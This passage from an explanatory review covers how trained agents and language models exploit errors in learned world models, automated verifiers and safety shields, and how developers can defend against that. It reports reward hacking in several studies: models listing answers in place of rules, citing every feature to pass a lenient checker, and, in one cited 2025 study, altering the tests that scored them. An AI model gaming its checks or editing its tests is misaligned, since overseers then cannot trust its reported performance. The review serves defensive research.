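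They started with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each learned to predict moves in a maze from 500 recorded examples. The networks tend to disagree where they have seen little data. RENEW starts more of its imagined runs in those places, collects comparisons between pairs of runs, and adjusts the model to make the more realistic run more likely. If ℓ(A) is the log-probability that the model gives to run A, the training treats

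1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

as the chance that A is more realistic than B. After a round of training, it measures the disagreement again and chooses new starting places.

The table shows the share of moves that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten repetitions. Both methods used 1,600 comparisons.

| Size of maze | Before repair | Starting places chosen evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
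| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW removed more than half of the errors in every maze, but 3 to 6 per cent of predictions were still wrong, and a planner could exploit those. The researchers measured the model's accuracy, not how agents behaved in the repaired model. The comparisons came from a program that knew the real maze, whereas people would make some mistakes. Learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to reach about the same accuracy as 1,000 real moves, so the method makes most sense where real data is dangerous or hard to collect.

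A more common remedy is pessimism, which lowers the score of any plan that relies on uncertain predictions:

pessimistic score = predicted reward − λ × disagreement.

A higher λ makes the agent more cautious, but it also keeps the agent away from good options it has little data about. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) reported that an ensemble was essential to its results, because agents that learned from a single model tended to suffer from that model's errors. In *StressDream* (2026), robot policies trained on deliberately unfavourable video predictions succeeded more often than policies trained on ordinary ones. But the search for unfavourable predictions sometimes raised its target score without meaningfully changing the video.

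Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. With a hand-written rule base, there is no disagreement to check unless developers compare it with a second one.

Exploitation isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual rewards on one simulated balancing task and found only small differences. The paper suggests this was because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned after every step, which gave errors little time to build up.

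### Training on the check's verdict

Training can make a temporary advantage permanent. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a language model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that pass.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using logic puzzles about trains. A model had to find a rule that explained why some trains go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checking program tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule, and GPT-5 sometimes wrote such a list in the form of a rule.

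GPT-5-mini did this on no puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Models without this kind of training, such as GPT-4o, never did it. To test the cause, the researchers trained two copies of one model with different checks. With the original check, a gap opened between the number of answers that passed and the number that contained a real rule. The other check renamed the trains and cars before testing the answer, so a list of names would fail but a real rule would still pass. With this check, the gap stayed near zero. The study covers only one type of puzzle.

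In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a small language model explain why a set of rules, like those that control agents' access to tools, allowed or blocked a request. The model had to cite features of the request, such as the tool, the destination or the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features decided each case. The true score rewarded the model for citing those features and leaving out the others. They then trained the model with various faulty checks while recording its true score, which started at 0.73.

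| Check used in training | Final true score (one or two runs) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Looks only at the decision, not the reasons | 0.71 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.88, 0.84 |

In the first run with the check that ignored unnecessary features, the model's score from that check reached 0.94 on new cases while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite almost every feature. In one explanation it cited eight when three had decided the case. With the check that tested only the decision, nearly every answer passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

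The missing rule did little harm because the check still ranked most explanations correctly. This result wouldn't apply to a check that has to stop bad actions, because without the rule, that check could let some of them through.

The size of the damage is uncertain. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the check that ignored unnecessary features always produced a lower true score than exact training. But the difference was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and it was statistically clear in seven of the ten. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect but couldn't confirm any as the main cause.

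*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views among researchers of how serious this problem is. One is that training still works when the check wrongly accepts a fair number of answers, and that any hacking comes from the model's earlier training. The other is that the training amplifies even a trace of hacking. The kind of error the check makes probably explains part of the disagreement. In Arunkumar and colleagues' original runs, lenient checks did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones that misranked answers equally often (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 7.3). A lenient check can consistently reward a bad habit, while one that is too strict mainly wastes some of the training.

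Better checks help, but they may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as judges of medical and scientific answers. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and the stronger one 92 per cent. When the weaker judge supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Using the stronger judge instead reduced this gap but didn't close it.

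Developers can look for weaknesses in a check before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each check pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The check that ignored unnecessary features did so 21 per cent of the time, and the check that looked only at the decision did so 50 per cent of the time, the same as chance. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends comparing strict and lenient versions of the same check, and fuzzing (testing a program with large numbers of unusual inputs). In its experiments on maths, code and tool calls, realistic bugs in the checks led to high rewards for wrong answers.

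### Agents trained behind a shield

A shield blocks bad actions during training, so the agent may never experience their consequences. Researchers can find out what the agent has learned by testing it without the shield.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents trained with and without a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, in a two-player version of the game Snake. When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, while the agent trained with one won 698. Penalising the agent for each blocked action raised this to 776 at best. The weakness showed only when the shield was removed, since all the agents won between 906 and 925 games with a shield in place.

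*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger drop. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and a safety filter corrected dangerous movements. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
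| Penalty for unsafe proposals | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A robot trained with the filter alone was worse at avoiding obstacles than one trained without any protection. The penalty produced almost all the lasting improvement, although the filter also prevented collisions during training. Adding the filter helped more when the robot's movement was randomly disturbed. Under those conditions, and with no filter at run time, the success rate was 91.7 per cent after training with both methods and 87.6 per cent after training with the penalty alone. A real humanoid robot trained with both methods also avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter.

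Removing the shield gradually can work very well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) switched off shields after 1,000 training episodes and let the agents continue learning. Averaged over six simulated environments, agents without a shield broke the safety rule 1,023 times after training, and agents that lost their shield suddenly broke it 502 times. Agents whose shield became gradually less likely to intervene broke it only five times. While the shield was being phased out, they had made a few mistakes, but it had still prevented most others.

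An agent's dependence on its shield does little harm if the shield stays in place and its model is right. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, an agent trained and used behind the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also recommends keeping the same filter during both training and use, because the agent learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

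The danger is in situations that the shield's model leaves out. In the example of the car approaching a cliff, the shield is built on the assumption that the brakes always work. An agent rewarded for speed may well learn to drive as fast as the shield allows, because during training the shield always slows it down in time. On a wet road, it would have no margin left. A more cautious driver would reach that dangerous position less often, so the shield's error would matter less.

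### Defences against optimisation

Developers can keep some checks out of training. The results of those checks remain informative because training hasn't selected for actions that pass them. This protection weakens if developers train 20 versions of an agent and release whichever one passes, because they are then selecting for agents that pass the reserved check. The reserved check also has to measure the right thing. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to cite almost everything got the highest overall score, although it tied for the lowest share of relevant features. An agent can still train and work behind the same shield, as long as developers test it with a separate check based on other knowledge.

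Comparing forecasts with real outcomes is the most direct defence, because an agent can't change what an action really does by finding an error in the store. The comparison has to continue as the agent changes. In *WoVR+* (2026), robots' success rates in a learned world model had a correlation of 0.97 with their real success rates across six combinations of task and policy, but the researchers measured this before they trained any policy inside the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy reaches, and describes a system that feeds the new policy's experience back into the model. Where real trials are expensive, *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) recommends using simulated runs for training only if they show both progress on the task and movements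 that match the robot's commands.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that a language model's training record gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers. In a simplified setting, hacking fell and correctness rose when the researchers checked whether some answers were actually correct and used the results to adjust the training. Such audits are harder for actions with delayed effects, and cannot be done safely for some irreversible actions.

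Using several different stores makes it harder to find an error that passes them all. Suppose an action must pass two checks that each miss 5 per cent of flawed revisions. With one check, the chance that at least one of 20 flawed revisions passes is 64 per cent. With both, it falls to about 5 per cent if their errors are independent, but only to about 37 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the figure measured earlier for leading language models. A rule base and a simulator will therefore usually be a better pair than two rule bases drafted by similar models. However, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that a second model in training takes more memory and computing time.

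An agent that can edit its store could also pass the check by changing the store instead of its plan. Helff and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models altered the tests that scored them. Agents should therefore have read-only access to the store. This is harder to arrange when the store is updated from the agent's experience, as in WALL-E 2.0, because the same language model chooses the actions and writes the rules. The agent could still propose new rules, but a person or a separate program would have to test them against recorded outcomes before they took effect.
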